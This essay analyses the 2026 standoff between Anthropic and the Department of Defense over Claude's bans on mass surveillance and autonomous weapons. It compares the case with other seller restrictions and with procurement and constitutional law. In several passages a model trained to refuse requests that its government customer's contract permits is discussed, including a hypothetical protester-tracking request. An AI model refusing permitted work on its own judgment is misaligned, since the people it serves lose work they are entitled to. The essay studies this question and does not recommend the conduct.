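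This argument has some merit. Voters didn't elect Amodei and can't remove him. His views about surveillance law might be wise, but a democracy doesn't normally let a company's chief executive decide what its army may do.

The main reply to the claim that Anthropic vetoed a military decision is that its refusal only stopped the department from using one company's product. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. If the department wanted to build an autonomous weapon, it could look for another supplier or develop its own model.

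It also matters that the request came from the department, and that Congress had not ordered any company to supply AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The word "lawful" in the department's clause covers everything the law permits, including many things it doesn't require. A citizen who declines to join the army when there is no draft does not overrule the elected government, and the same seems true of a company that declines a contract.

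A defender of the department could answer that the President is elected too, and that Congress can't be expected to vote on every contract clause. That is a good argument for letting the department decide what the military does and buys, but it doesn't give it authority over what a private company offers for sale.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) makes a more technical version of the objection. It defines "decision sovereignty" as the state's ability to keep control over an AI-supported decision, including which model is used, when that model changes, what limits apply and who approves the final action. A supplier can weaken this control without giving anyone an order, for example by updating the model or threatening to withdraw it. Control can also weaken if military staff get used to a supplier's limits and gradually stop asking for anything beyond them.

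Their remedy is for the military to treat commercial models as replaceable parts, connected through state-owned software, without forcing suppliers to do anything. That software would choose between models, apply the rules, keep records and require human approval. The paper is purely conceptual and promotes its own design, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work. The design also wouldn't help if every available model had been trained to refuse the same task. But it suggests that a government worried about private vetoes can regain a lot of control by changing how it buys and builds its AI systems.

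### When the supplier is hard to replace

The reply that the department can buy elsewhere depends on how good the alternatives are, and in February 2026 they were not very good. Claude was then the only frontier AI tool that government users had for information classified up to the secret level, according to the Center for American Progress.

TechNet's brief provides more evidence that customers who depend on Claude can't quickly replace it, although the associations behind the brief supported Anthropic. According to the brief, many of their members had found "no viable substitute for some Claude workflows", and for some, replacing Claude would take at least six months of development. TechNet used these facts to show how much the designation was harming other companies.

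This is a good reason for a supplier to give plenty of notice before withdrawing and to help the customer move, as Amodei offered to do. It also gave Anthropic real bargaining power, but only temporarily. The department was negotiating with OpenAI before the ultimatum expired, and by September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The objection would be much stronger if every capable developer refused the same use, even without any agreement between them. The department would then have no capable model for that use, at least until it built its own. Some people would call a refusal coercive in that situation, but whether it is depends on what the department was entitled to.

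American law has an old precedent for regulating private businesses that the public can't avoid. In Munn v. Illinois (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap what grain elevators charged to store farmers' crops before shipment. Nine firms controlled Chicago's elevators. The Court held that owners who use their property in a way that affects the whole community must accept some public control.

If a handful of AI companies became as hard to avoid as the grain elevators in Munn, Congress would have a good case for regulating their terms. O'Neill complains that AI companies want the benefits of being essential without the responsibilities, and general legislation would be a sensible way to impose those responsibilities. Illinois regulated the elevators through a law that applied to the whole trade. Munn offers much less support for an official who gives a single company three days to change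 its contract.

### Does entering defence work change the answer?

O'Neill also thinks that Anthropic gave up its right to refuse when it went into the defence business. In her view, a company can't sell to the military, advertise itself as indispensable and then decide when the country may use its technology. Thayer likewise objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

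A company that enters a market accepts obligations, mostly through the contracts it signs. Anthropic's terms included the two bans, and the department had used Claude Gov under those terms since March 2025. If entering the relationship counts as consent, the department also consented to the bans.

A defence contract also doesn't automatically allow the government to use a product however it likes. TechNet points out that since 1994 Congress has required agencies to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable. Agencies usually accept the seller's commercial terms and add clauses that the law requires or that fit normal commercial practice. This helps Anthropic only to a limited extent, because it partly tailored its terms for military customers to them. Hegseth's January 2026 memo also gave later bidders notice that the department wanted different terms.

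Thayer's better argument is that selling to the military with exceptions can be worse than not selling to it at all. The military won't plan an operation around a product it can't buy, but it may come to rely on one sold with exceptions and then discover in a crisis that the company interprets an exception differently. AFPI argued in its brief that a vendor who can withhold, alter or put conditions on access creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

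The risk is real, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic owed the department the uses it had withheld. Clearer drafting would remove much of the risk. The parties could define "mass surveillance" precisely, name someone to settle disagreements, and promise that service will continue during a dispute. If that isn't enough, the department can choose a supplier that excludes no uses.

Requiring developers to sell their products for every use or not at all could also hurt the military. Anthropic was offering Claude for nearly every use the department wanted. Under such a rule, a company with similar principles might refuse to sell to the department at all. TechNet warned that technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk.

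### Was it wise to refuse?

A company can have the right to refuse a sale and still make a mistake by refusing. The Center for American Progress admired Anthropic's stand but doubted that usage policies can do much to restrain a government. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so the clauses it fought for would have been very hard to enforce. The think tank wanted Congress to write the limits into law.

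A developer that refuses can also be replaced. OpenAI had the outline of a deal within days, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to keep AI out of the uses it was worried about. If the replacement were less reliable or its maker less careful, the public could end up worse off. This matters a lot to someone who judges a refusal by its results, but less to the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, who think some things are wrong to take part in whether or not somebody else will do them.

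People with long national security experience disagree about this too. In October 2026, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of former security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, Foretek (2026) reported. Anthropic's supporters argued that day, among other things, that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

Losing the sale would not have hurt Anthropic much financially. The Center for American Progress put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, and the department's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of that. The threatened penalties could have cost the company more, because they could drive away customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. A small company that sold mainly to the military would have had the same right to refuse, but losing a single contract might have put it out of business.

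## How do sellers of other goods restrict their customers?

Other companies have also tried to stop governments from using their products in certain ways. Their success depended mostly on how much control they still had over the product when the government wanted to use it.

### Drugs bought for executions

Many US states execute prisoners with drugs that hospitals use in surgery. Several makers object, and forbid their distributors to sell the drugs for executions. The restriction is in a contract between the maker and the distributor, so the prison may never have agreed to it.

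Arkansas planned eight executions in eleven days in April 2017. Its prison department had bought one of the three execution drugs, a Pfizer paralytic called vecuronium bromide, from the distributor McKesson. Pfizer told McKesson that the sale violated their distribution agreement, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group that tracks capital punishment. McKesson (2017) accused the prison department of buying the drug under the pretence that it was for medical use. FindLaw reported that a McKesson salesman, who had exchanged texts with a prison official about the purchase, testified that the official never told him about the executions.

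McKesson sued to get the drug back. A county court temporarily barred the state from using it on 14 April, and Judge Alice Gray later issued an injunction. The Arkansas Supreme Court lifted the injunction on a day the state hoped to carry out two executions, according to UALR Public Radio. Arkansas then executed four of the eight men. The lawsuit was still going in July, according to UALR Public Radio's *Arkansas Appealing Judge's Ruling On Execution Drug Lawsuit* (2017), but by then McKesson could at most prevent further executions.

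A drug maker had more success in Nevada, which planned to execute Scott Dozier on 11 July 2018. Alvogen, which made the sedative midazolam, sued the day before. The Nevada Independent's *Drugmaker sues, asks court to block use of its product* reports Alvogen's claim that the state had bought the drug on false pretences while knowing that the company objected. Hours before the planned execution, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using the drug, even though Dozier wanted to die, according to CBS News' *Scott Dozier case*. She issued a longer injunction after a week-long hearing.

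Two other makers, Sandoz and Hikma, had the same objection but did not get an injunction. Gonzalez said she was "disturbed by the conduct of the State", but according to the Death Penalty Information Center, neither company had shown that it had sales controls in place with the distributor, Cardinal Health, when Nevada bought the drugs. A maker that wants to restrict how its product is used therefore needs to set up the restriction with its distributors before the sale.

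Nevada appealed, but the Supreme Court of Nevada's *State v. Alvogen, Inc.* found that the appeals were no longer viable, partly because the state had no execution scheduled. In a settlement, the state returned the drugs for a refund, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. They had expired by then. Alvogen prevailed, but the case depended on the state's "bad faith" and "subterfuge", so it is little guide to how courts would treat a government that is open about its intentions.

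### Barrett and the Los Angeles police

Barrett Firearms makes .50-calibre rifles. California generally banned the manufacture, sale and possession of such rifles from 1 January 2005, with the same basic exceptions as its assault weapon rules (California Department of Justice, *50 BMG Rifles*, 2004). Those exceptions let police departments keep buying them. The company's founder, Ronnie Barrett, had written to the state Assembly urging it to reject the ban. *Looking Back* (Barrett, 2011) reprints his letter.

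Barrett's best-known refusal came two years before California's ban and concerned one city, though people often say he cut off the state's police in response to the ban. *What if Firearms Manufacturers Shrugged?* (Barrett, 2003) reproduced his letter of 11 December 2002 to William Bratton, the Los Angeles police chief, about one of the department's own rifles. Barrett did not want to service rifles for officials who were trying to ban them for everyone else. *Panel OKs Ban on Sale of .50-Caliber Guns*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Bratton called the rifles a menace and backed a ban on selling them in the city.

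Barrett could enforce his restriction only by withholding sales and repairs. The police already owned their rifle and could keep firing it until it broke, and other companies also made .50-calibre rifles. California does not appear to have tried to compel him to sell or make repairs, and it passed its ban despite his refusal.

Barrett also objected to the customer's politics and had no complaint about how the police used the rifle. His refusal was a boycott meant to influence a law, whereas Anthropic objected to particular uses of its product.

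### Services that the seller can switch off

Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to fly drones and aim artillery. In 2022 Ukraine wanted to use it in a drone attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Early reports, based on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, said that Musk had ordered the coverage turned off. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated Starlink there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to do so because he wanted to avoid escalating the war (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson clarified his account, and CNN and the *Washington Post* corrected theirs. Ukrainian officials were still furious, according to Axios' *Ukraine slams Musk for withholding internet service for attack on Russian navy* (2023).

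It made little practical difference to the people planning the attack whether Musk had cut the service off or refused to extend it. The distinction matters more for judging SpaceX, because a customer has a stronger complaint about losing a service it already relies on. SpaceX came closer to taking away such a service in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had acted to limit Ukraine's military use of Starlink. She said the service "was never intended to be weaponized". Fortune (2023) noted that Ukraine had no viable alternative.

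After SpaceX prevailed at Sevastopol, the US government used a purchase contract to settle in advance who would control Starlink in later operations. On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon approved a deal to buy Starlink service for Ukraine that Musk could not disable at will, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site.

Microsoft used a similar switch against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibit this use, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

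On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services after finding preliminary evidence that supported the reports. It kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). Brad Smith, its president, said the company had reviewed the decision with Israel's defence ministry, JNS reported.

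Microsoft did not have to go to court because the services ran on its own computers. But it investigated this use only after journalists had reported it, and the customer had time to prepare. The unit appears to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to *Guardian* extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft's enforcement of its terms therefore probably did not end the surveillance.

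### Google and Project Maven

Google restricted the US military in 2018 only by deciding not to sign another contract. In September 2017 it had agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The AI was meant to interpret video and improve the targeting of drone strikes, according to *Reports*, an Associated Press story carried by C4ISRNET. Google sold it through another contractor, ECS Federal. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives played down the deal as worth $9 million, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

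Google employees protested the company's AI drone contract with the Pentagon, and several resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). This gave the Pentagon about nine months to find other suppliers, and it did not try to force Google to continue.

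Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven, but the project continued without it. Google published principles in June 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons, then dropped that pledge in February 2025. It has since signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees objected again, but that their leverage appears limited.

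Even an orderly exit can do lasting damage to a seller's relationship with its customer. Wildeford writes in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that programmes which had taken months to plan and staff had to start over, and that the episode convinced defence officials that Silicon Valley companies would abandon them when politics made the work awkward. Some of that distrust later carried over to Anthropic.

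### Why arms makers don't choose the targets

The department's supporters prefer to compare Anthropic with weapons makers. "Raytheon does not tell the Pentagon which targets to hit", as Wildeford puts it, and Lockheed Martin does not choose missions for its aircraft. This is a fair description of the arms industry, but it is harder to say whether the reason is law, contract or custom.

Law is the weakest explanation for why arms makers rarely restrict how the military uses their products. The government can use the Defense Production Act to make a company fill a military order, as it did with the makers of Agent Orange, but no general US statute forbids an arms maker from proposing a use restriction. Contracts explain more, because under US procurement rules the government normally owns goods once it formally accepts them. The military also specifies many of its weapons in detail and pays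 to develop them.

The rest seems to be custom, reinforced by commercial pressure. A missile maker depends heavily on one government, which must also approve its exports, so it has little reason to propose limits that government would dislike. Arms makers do keep control when it is profitable. For example, the department has long depended on Lockheed Martin for some of the technical data it needs to repair the F-35 fighter.

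Use restrictions are common in the arms trade, but governments usually set them. The US Arms Export Control Act allows sales to foreign governments for specified purposes, such as legitimate self-defence and internal security. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, and until November 2024 the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Armies dislike these restrictions, but they still buy and use the weapons. A defender of the department can reply that elected governments set those limits. That is a good point about who should set restrictions, but it doesn't show that a military can't work with a restricted product.

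Weapons makers can also decide earlier than AI developers which uses of their products they will accept. A missile maker knows from the beginning that its product will kill people, and it can refuse to build it. Textron, for example, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't decide on any particular use when it builds the model, so a usage policy is often its first chance to do so.

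The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the uses of AI on future battlefields "keep changing", unlike those of a gun or a jet engine. Michael said Anthropic had offered him exceptions for cases such as hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, but that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, SecurityWeek reported. He was right that a list of exceptions will always be incomplete. But an "any lawful use" clause creates the same uncertainty for the developer, which has to approve 20 years of uses without knowing what they will be.

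The comparison also overstates what Anthropic wanted, since Anthropic did not ask to approve targets. The arms industry's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's restrictions is probably the operating limits that come with an aircraft, such as a maximum speed or load. The manufacturer supplies the engineering data, and the armed services decide what risks to take. That practice supports the department's position on autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mostly about reliability, but it has little bearing on mass surveillance.

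### Selling, licensing and hosting

A seller's legal control also depends on whether it sells a product, licenses it or runs it as a service. For example, a patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, but that power ends for a particular item once the owner sells it. Lawyers call this patent exhaustion.

The leading case is Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017). Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. It also put a chip in each cartridge to prevent reuse. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, got around the chips, refilled the cartridges and resold them. Lexmark sued one of these companies, Impression Products, for patent infringement.

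The Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark, holding that the company gave up its patent rights in the cartridges when it sold them, whatever its customers had promised. The promises might still be "clear and enforceable under contract law", but Lexmark could enforce them only against the customers who had made them, and Impression Products had made none.

A drug maker has the same problem when a prison obtains its product. A patent won't let the company control a vial it has already sold, so it has to rely on its contract with the distributor or show that the buyer deceived someone.

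Software companies usually license copies of their software instead of selling them, giving customers permission to use the copies on certain terms. In Vernor v. Autodesk (2010), the Ninth Circuit decided whether a customer was only a licensee by considering whether the agreement said so, significantly restricted transfers, and imposed notable restrictions on use. A developer that supplies model weights under such an agreement can keep its terms in force after delivery.

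But breaking a licence term is often only a breach of contract. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that *World of Warcraft* players broke their agreement but did not infringe copyright when they used a program to play the game for them. This was because the rule against such programs did not protect any of the rights that copyright gives. A ban on using a model for surveillance looks similar. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all.

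The US government also has an advantage over other customers. When it uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, federal law generally lets the owner claim money but not get a court order to stop the use. A developer might therefore prove that an agency broke a valid licence and still be unable to end the use through intellectual property law.

A hosted service avoids most of these difficulties because the customer never receives the product. The company can close the account, as Microsoft did, and a customer who thinks the closure was wrong then has to sue. Anthropic has this kind of control over models on its own servers, but gave it up when it supplied Claude Gov for classified systems. Its terms there are like a software licence, though in practice it is in much the same position as a drug company that has already sold its product.

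### Which comparison comes closest?

| Product | Control after delivery | Substitutes | Form of the limit | Cost of sudden refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution drugs | None without a court order | Few, since several makers objected | Written into distribution agreements | A delayed execution |
| Barrett rifles | None over the rifle, some over repairs | Other rifle makers | A refusal to deal | Low |
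| Starlink near Crimea | Continuous | No viable alternative | Built into the coverage area | A failed attack and possibly lost lives |
| Microsoft cloud services | Continuous | Other cloud companies | Written, and enforced by closing accounts | Moderate, lower with warning |
| Google's work on Maven | Ended with the contract | Other contractors | A refusal to renew | Low, with nine months' notice |
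| Aircraft and missiles | Little over use, more over parts and repairs | Few for major systems | Usually none set by the maker | High if parts stop during a war |
| Claude Gov | None over the deployed model, but Anthropic trains the next one | Few in February 2026, more by September | Written, though training can add refusals | Low at first, rising as the model ages |

Execution drugs are the closest comparison to an AI model on a classified network. Alvogen could not disable its midazolam inside a Nevada prison, just as Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed Claude model. The drug makers and Anthropic also relied on written terms that intermediaries had accepted, and they objected to legal uses of their products.

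The drug makers' cases differ from Anthropic's in what was kept secret. Arkansas and Nevada were accused of hiding their purpose from their suppliers, while the Department of Defense openly asked Anthropic to change its terms. Executions are also public and scheduled in advance, so the drug makers could find out about them and sue in time. Anthropic would probably never learn that an analyst on a classified network had broken its ban on mass surveillance, so its written restriction was weaker than the drug makers' in that respect.

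A prison needs each batch of a drug to be the same as the last, but a military customer wants each new AI model to be better, and only Anthropic can train the next Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this, finding it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The drug case would have raised the same worry only if Nevada had feared that Alvogen might secretly change its next batch.

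Starlink is the best comparison for what the department feared, because SpaceX can cut off a customer's service in the middle of an operation. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael said he was shocked to discover how much the military relied on Anthropic, and that he said the company had asked Palantir whether its AI was used in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The D.C. Circuit's opinion described doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. However, Anthropic could not shut off Claude Gov during an operation.

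Google's exit from Maven is closer to how Anthropic actually behaved. Both companies declined to continue on terms they disliked and were willing to leave in an orderly way. But Google wanted to leave the project, while Anthropic wanted to stay on its existing terms. The Pentagon let Google's contract run out but gave Anthropic an ultimatum.

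## What terms may a government insist on as a buyer?

Under US law, the government is almost as free as a private company to insist on its own terms when it buys. In Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940), steel companies objected to minimum wages that the Labor Department had set for government suppliers. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to sue, reasoning that the government, like a private business, may choose whom it deals with and "fix the terms and conditions upon which it will make needed purchases".

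Courts generally give the government more discretion when it buys than when it regulates, because a purchasing term binds only the companies that agree to it. A law requiring every AI developer to permit surveillance would also bind companies that had never sold anything to the government.

### What still binds a buyer

Courts sometimes stop the government from using its purchases to regulate. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, although federal labour law allows employers to do so. In Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996), the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that the government was only protecting its own supplies, because the order set labour policy for a large part of the economy. An "any lawful use" clause is much closer to ordinary purchasing, since it concerns how the government uses the product it buys.

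Procurement statutes also set some limits. Agencies generally have to invite public comment on significant new purchasing rules. Under the standard federal terms for commercial products, both parties must agree to any change, so an agency can't add an "any lawful use" clause on its own partway through a contract.

These protections are weaker in defence. The Department of Defense's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction", a type of agreement that most procurement rules don't cover.

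### Hegseth's memorandum

Hegseth's January instruction was part of the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put the "any lawful use" clause into the department's AI contracts, which would include contracts with companies that resell another developer's model.

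The clause does not prevent a model from refusing a request that the contract allows. Hegseth did not tell suppliers to switch off filters or retrain models to stop them refusing.

In the same paragraph, he did rule out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and he ordered tests of objectivity within 90 days. A refusal to help with a chemical weapon is not obviously ideological, but officials would have some room to decide what counts as ideological.

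Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. That leaves a developer little time to train a separate military version. Unless the developer has prepared one in advance, the department may get the commercial model with its trained refusals intact.

### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns how a model behaves, regardless of what its usage policy allows. Trump accepted that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, but claimed that it has a duty to be selective about the models it buys.

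The order requires large language models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral. A developer may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must put the two principles into new contracts for language models. Where practicable, they should also add the principles to existing contracts, at the latest before extending those contracts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default.

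Vendors must also provide their acceptable use policies. Vought did not tell agencies to reject a vendor because its policy forbids some uses. An agency may ask what kinds of output a vendor's safety filters restrict, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow it for those too. It expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

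Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation is a weakness if the aim is to find biased models. It also makes the guidance a poor way to control how developers train their models.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) made a much broader demand on 6 March 2026, a week after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract.

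Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but this rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

A developer would therefore have had to give up its use restrictions and switch off any filter that enforced them. It is less clear how the terms would have applied to trained refusals. If a model had learned to refuse surveillance work because its developer disapproved of such work, the refusal would have violated the first sentence, but the second would have excused the developer from retraining the model to remove it. The developer might still have had to try remedies short of retraining, such as changing the standing instructions that the model receives with each request.

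The last paragraph of GSA's draft let an agency and a vendor revise the licence for a particular order, so a developer with enough bargaining power could have negotiated its restrictions back in.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the draft's irrevocable licence, and industry objected to several other parts. GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it limited the government's use of the model to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and to commercially available features. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) notes that GSA also dropped the ban on policy-based refusals.

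GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to older ones, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", an agency-wide departure from its existing regulations, and plans a formal rulemaking later.

The final clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It doesn't cancel every use restriction. For example, a ban on surveillance wouldn't conflict with a contract for summarising benefit claims, but it could conflict with one that specifically ordered surveillance analysis.

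GSA's final clause also relaxes the rules on bias, replacing the detailed neutrality requirements with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). But the President's order still requires the original principles, as Will notes in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The vendor must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. An agency can therefore want a developer's safety features to stay in place while objecting to restrictions on its own work.

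### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI published the main terms of its agreement with the Department of Defense on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The company said it would not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. But it also accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and it based its limit on weapons largely on existing rules.

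Under that limit, the department may not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows some autonomous weapons after senior officials have reviewed them. A contract that refers to the directive therefore forbids much less than Anthropic's ban did.

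The department can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI said that its agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. If that is right, the department could not loosen the contract's limit just by issuing a new directive.

OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. The first published terms mostly cited the Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes. After heavy criticism, Altman announced an amendment on 2 March that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially bought personal data. The government can often buy such data legally, so the amendment appears to restrict use more than the law does. That reading is open to dispute because the wording also ties the ban to applicable law.

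OpenAI also kept control of its safety features and said its security-cleared staff would stay involved. The department thus accepted a limit on surveillance and a supplier that could block requests, so its opposition to supplier vetoes looks less absolute than it does in Hegseth's memorandum.

Google seems to have kept less control. In April, The Information reported that Google's agreement for classified work allowed "any lawful government purpose". The parties reportedly agreed that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google reportedly got no power to veto lawful operations, and it agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If so, the limits on surveillance and weapons are mainly a statement of intent.

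xAI accepted the department's "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, according to Axios. Those terms would leave the law as the only limit on use. How much control xAI kept over Grok's trained refusals and filters is less clear.

| Developer | Use restrictions in the contract | Limits by reference to existing rules | Control of safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Domestic surveillance, after the March amendment | Autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions | Kept |
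| Google (as reported) | Statements of intended use, with no veto | Lawful government purposes | Partly given up |
| xAI (as reported) | None known | Lawful uses | Unclear |

### One request under different contracts

Suppose the Department of Defense has bought phone location data from a data broker. A military analyst asks an AI model to identify the Americans who attended three protests outside an army base and to map where else they went that month. Assume that the purchase and the analysis are legal, but that the AI supplier's usage policy forbids the analysis as mass surveillance.

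Under Claude Gov's original terms, the analyst would break the contract by making the request. The model might still answer, so the restriction would work only if the analyst or a supervisor knew about it and followed it.

Under a plain "any lawful use" clause, the analyst could make the request without breaking the contract, but the model might still refuse because of its training. The department couldn't then claim that the developer had broken the contract unless it also required the model to perform that kind of task.

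OpenAI's original contract mostly required the analyst to follow the surveillance laws it cited, which she was doing. The amended version explicitly bans deliberate tracking with commercially bought data, so her request would probably break it. A government lawyer could reply that the ban applies only "consistent with applicable laws", and those laws permit the analysis. OpenAI might not need to win that argument, because it could block the request with a filter.

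The analyst would have a better chance under the reported Google terms. Her lawyers could argue that monitoring a few hundred protesters isn't "mass" surveillance, or that her own review of the results is enough human oversight. If Google's filter still blocked the request, the government could ask the company to adjust the filter.

Suppose the analyst works for a civilian agency that buys its AI through GSA. Under the March draft, the licence would have covered her request, and the vendor could not have used a policy filter to block it. Under the June draft, whether the request was covered would have depended on what the agency had ordered. A contract for summarising documents would not have covered tracking protesters, even if the tracking was lawful, but a contract for analysing location data might have. If it did, the clause would have overridden the vendor's usage policy.

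### What Congress could change

Congress could settle much of this by changing what is lawful. If it banned the military from using AI to track Americans with purchased data, the analyst's request would fall outside every "any lawful use" clause, and no developer would have to negotiate. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, takes this approach and would restrict the department's use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, autonomous killing and launching nuclear weapons.

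If Congress sets such limits, it will most likely do so in the annual defence authorisation bill, which it usually passes in December. It could instead use the fiscal 2027 bill to regulate the contracts. It could require an "any lawful use" clause, which would turn Hegseth's policy into a statute that a later defence secretary couldn't withdraw. Or it could forbid the department to insist on one, which would let developers keep use restrictions but would protect the public only from misuse of those developers' models.

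A law banning the use itself protects people whichever model the department buys. It also addresses the complaint that a company is making military policy. Developers would still have a reason to negotiate over reliability, since Congress is unlikely to keep up with how each new model fails.

### Unconstitutional conditions

The Constitution also limits what a government can demand in return for its money. An unconstitutional condition requires someone to give up a constitutional right in order to receive a government benefit. The government can be barred from attaching such a condition even if it could withhold the benefit altogether.

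The leading modern case on speech is Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013). Congress had funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. The groups could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and most of them had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several groups challenged the second condition. They did not support prostitution, but feared that adopting a policy against it would make working with prostitutes harder and restrict what they could say with their own money.

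The Supreme Court ruled for the groups by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. The ban on spending public money to promote prostitution defined what the government was paying for. Requiring a group to adopt the government's opinion as its own controlled speech outside the programme, because the group could not hold that opinion only while working on the programme.

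Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the government could reasonably choose partners that shared its aims, and compared the requirement to selecting people suited to a job. His argument has some force when a programme depends on an organisation's commitment to its purpose, but it would let the government use its spending to secure a great deal of agreement with its views.

The case concerned grants, but the Constitution also protects companies that sell to the government. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), the Supreme Court held that a rubbish collector could sue if a county ended his contract because he had criticised its officials. The county could still defend its decision by showing that it had good reasons, as governments can when they dismiss an employee.

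An "any lawful use" clause that covers only the government's own work seems constitutional, because it defines what the government is buying. Anthropic could accept the clause for Claude Gov, keep its bans for everyone else and still argue that the military shouldn't use AI for mass surveillance. Even if a court treated Claude's answers as Anthropic's speech, the government would be specifying the answers it pays for. A developer that finds the clause intolerable has to decline the contract. Whether the government may punish a developer for declining, or for criticising the clause in public, is a separate question.

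Suppose the department offered to buy Claude only if Anthropic dropped its surveillance ban for every customer, or retrained commercial Claude to praise the government's surveillance policy. Neither change would give the department anything it needs for its own work. The second would also interfere with speech outside the programme, so Anthropic would have a strong defence under the rule in Alliance for Open Society.

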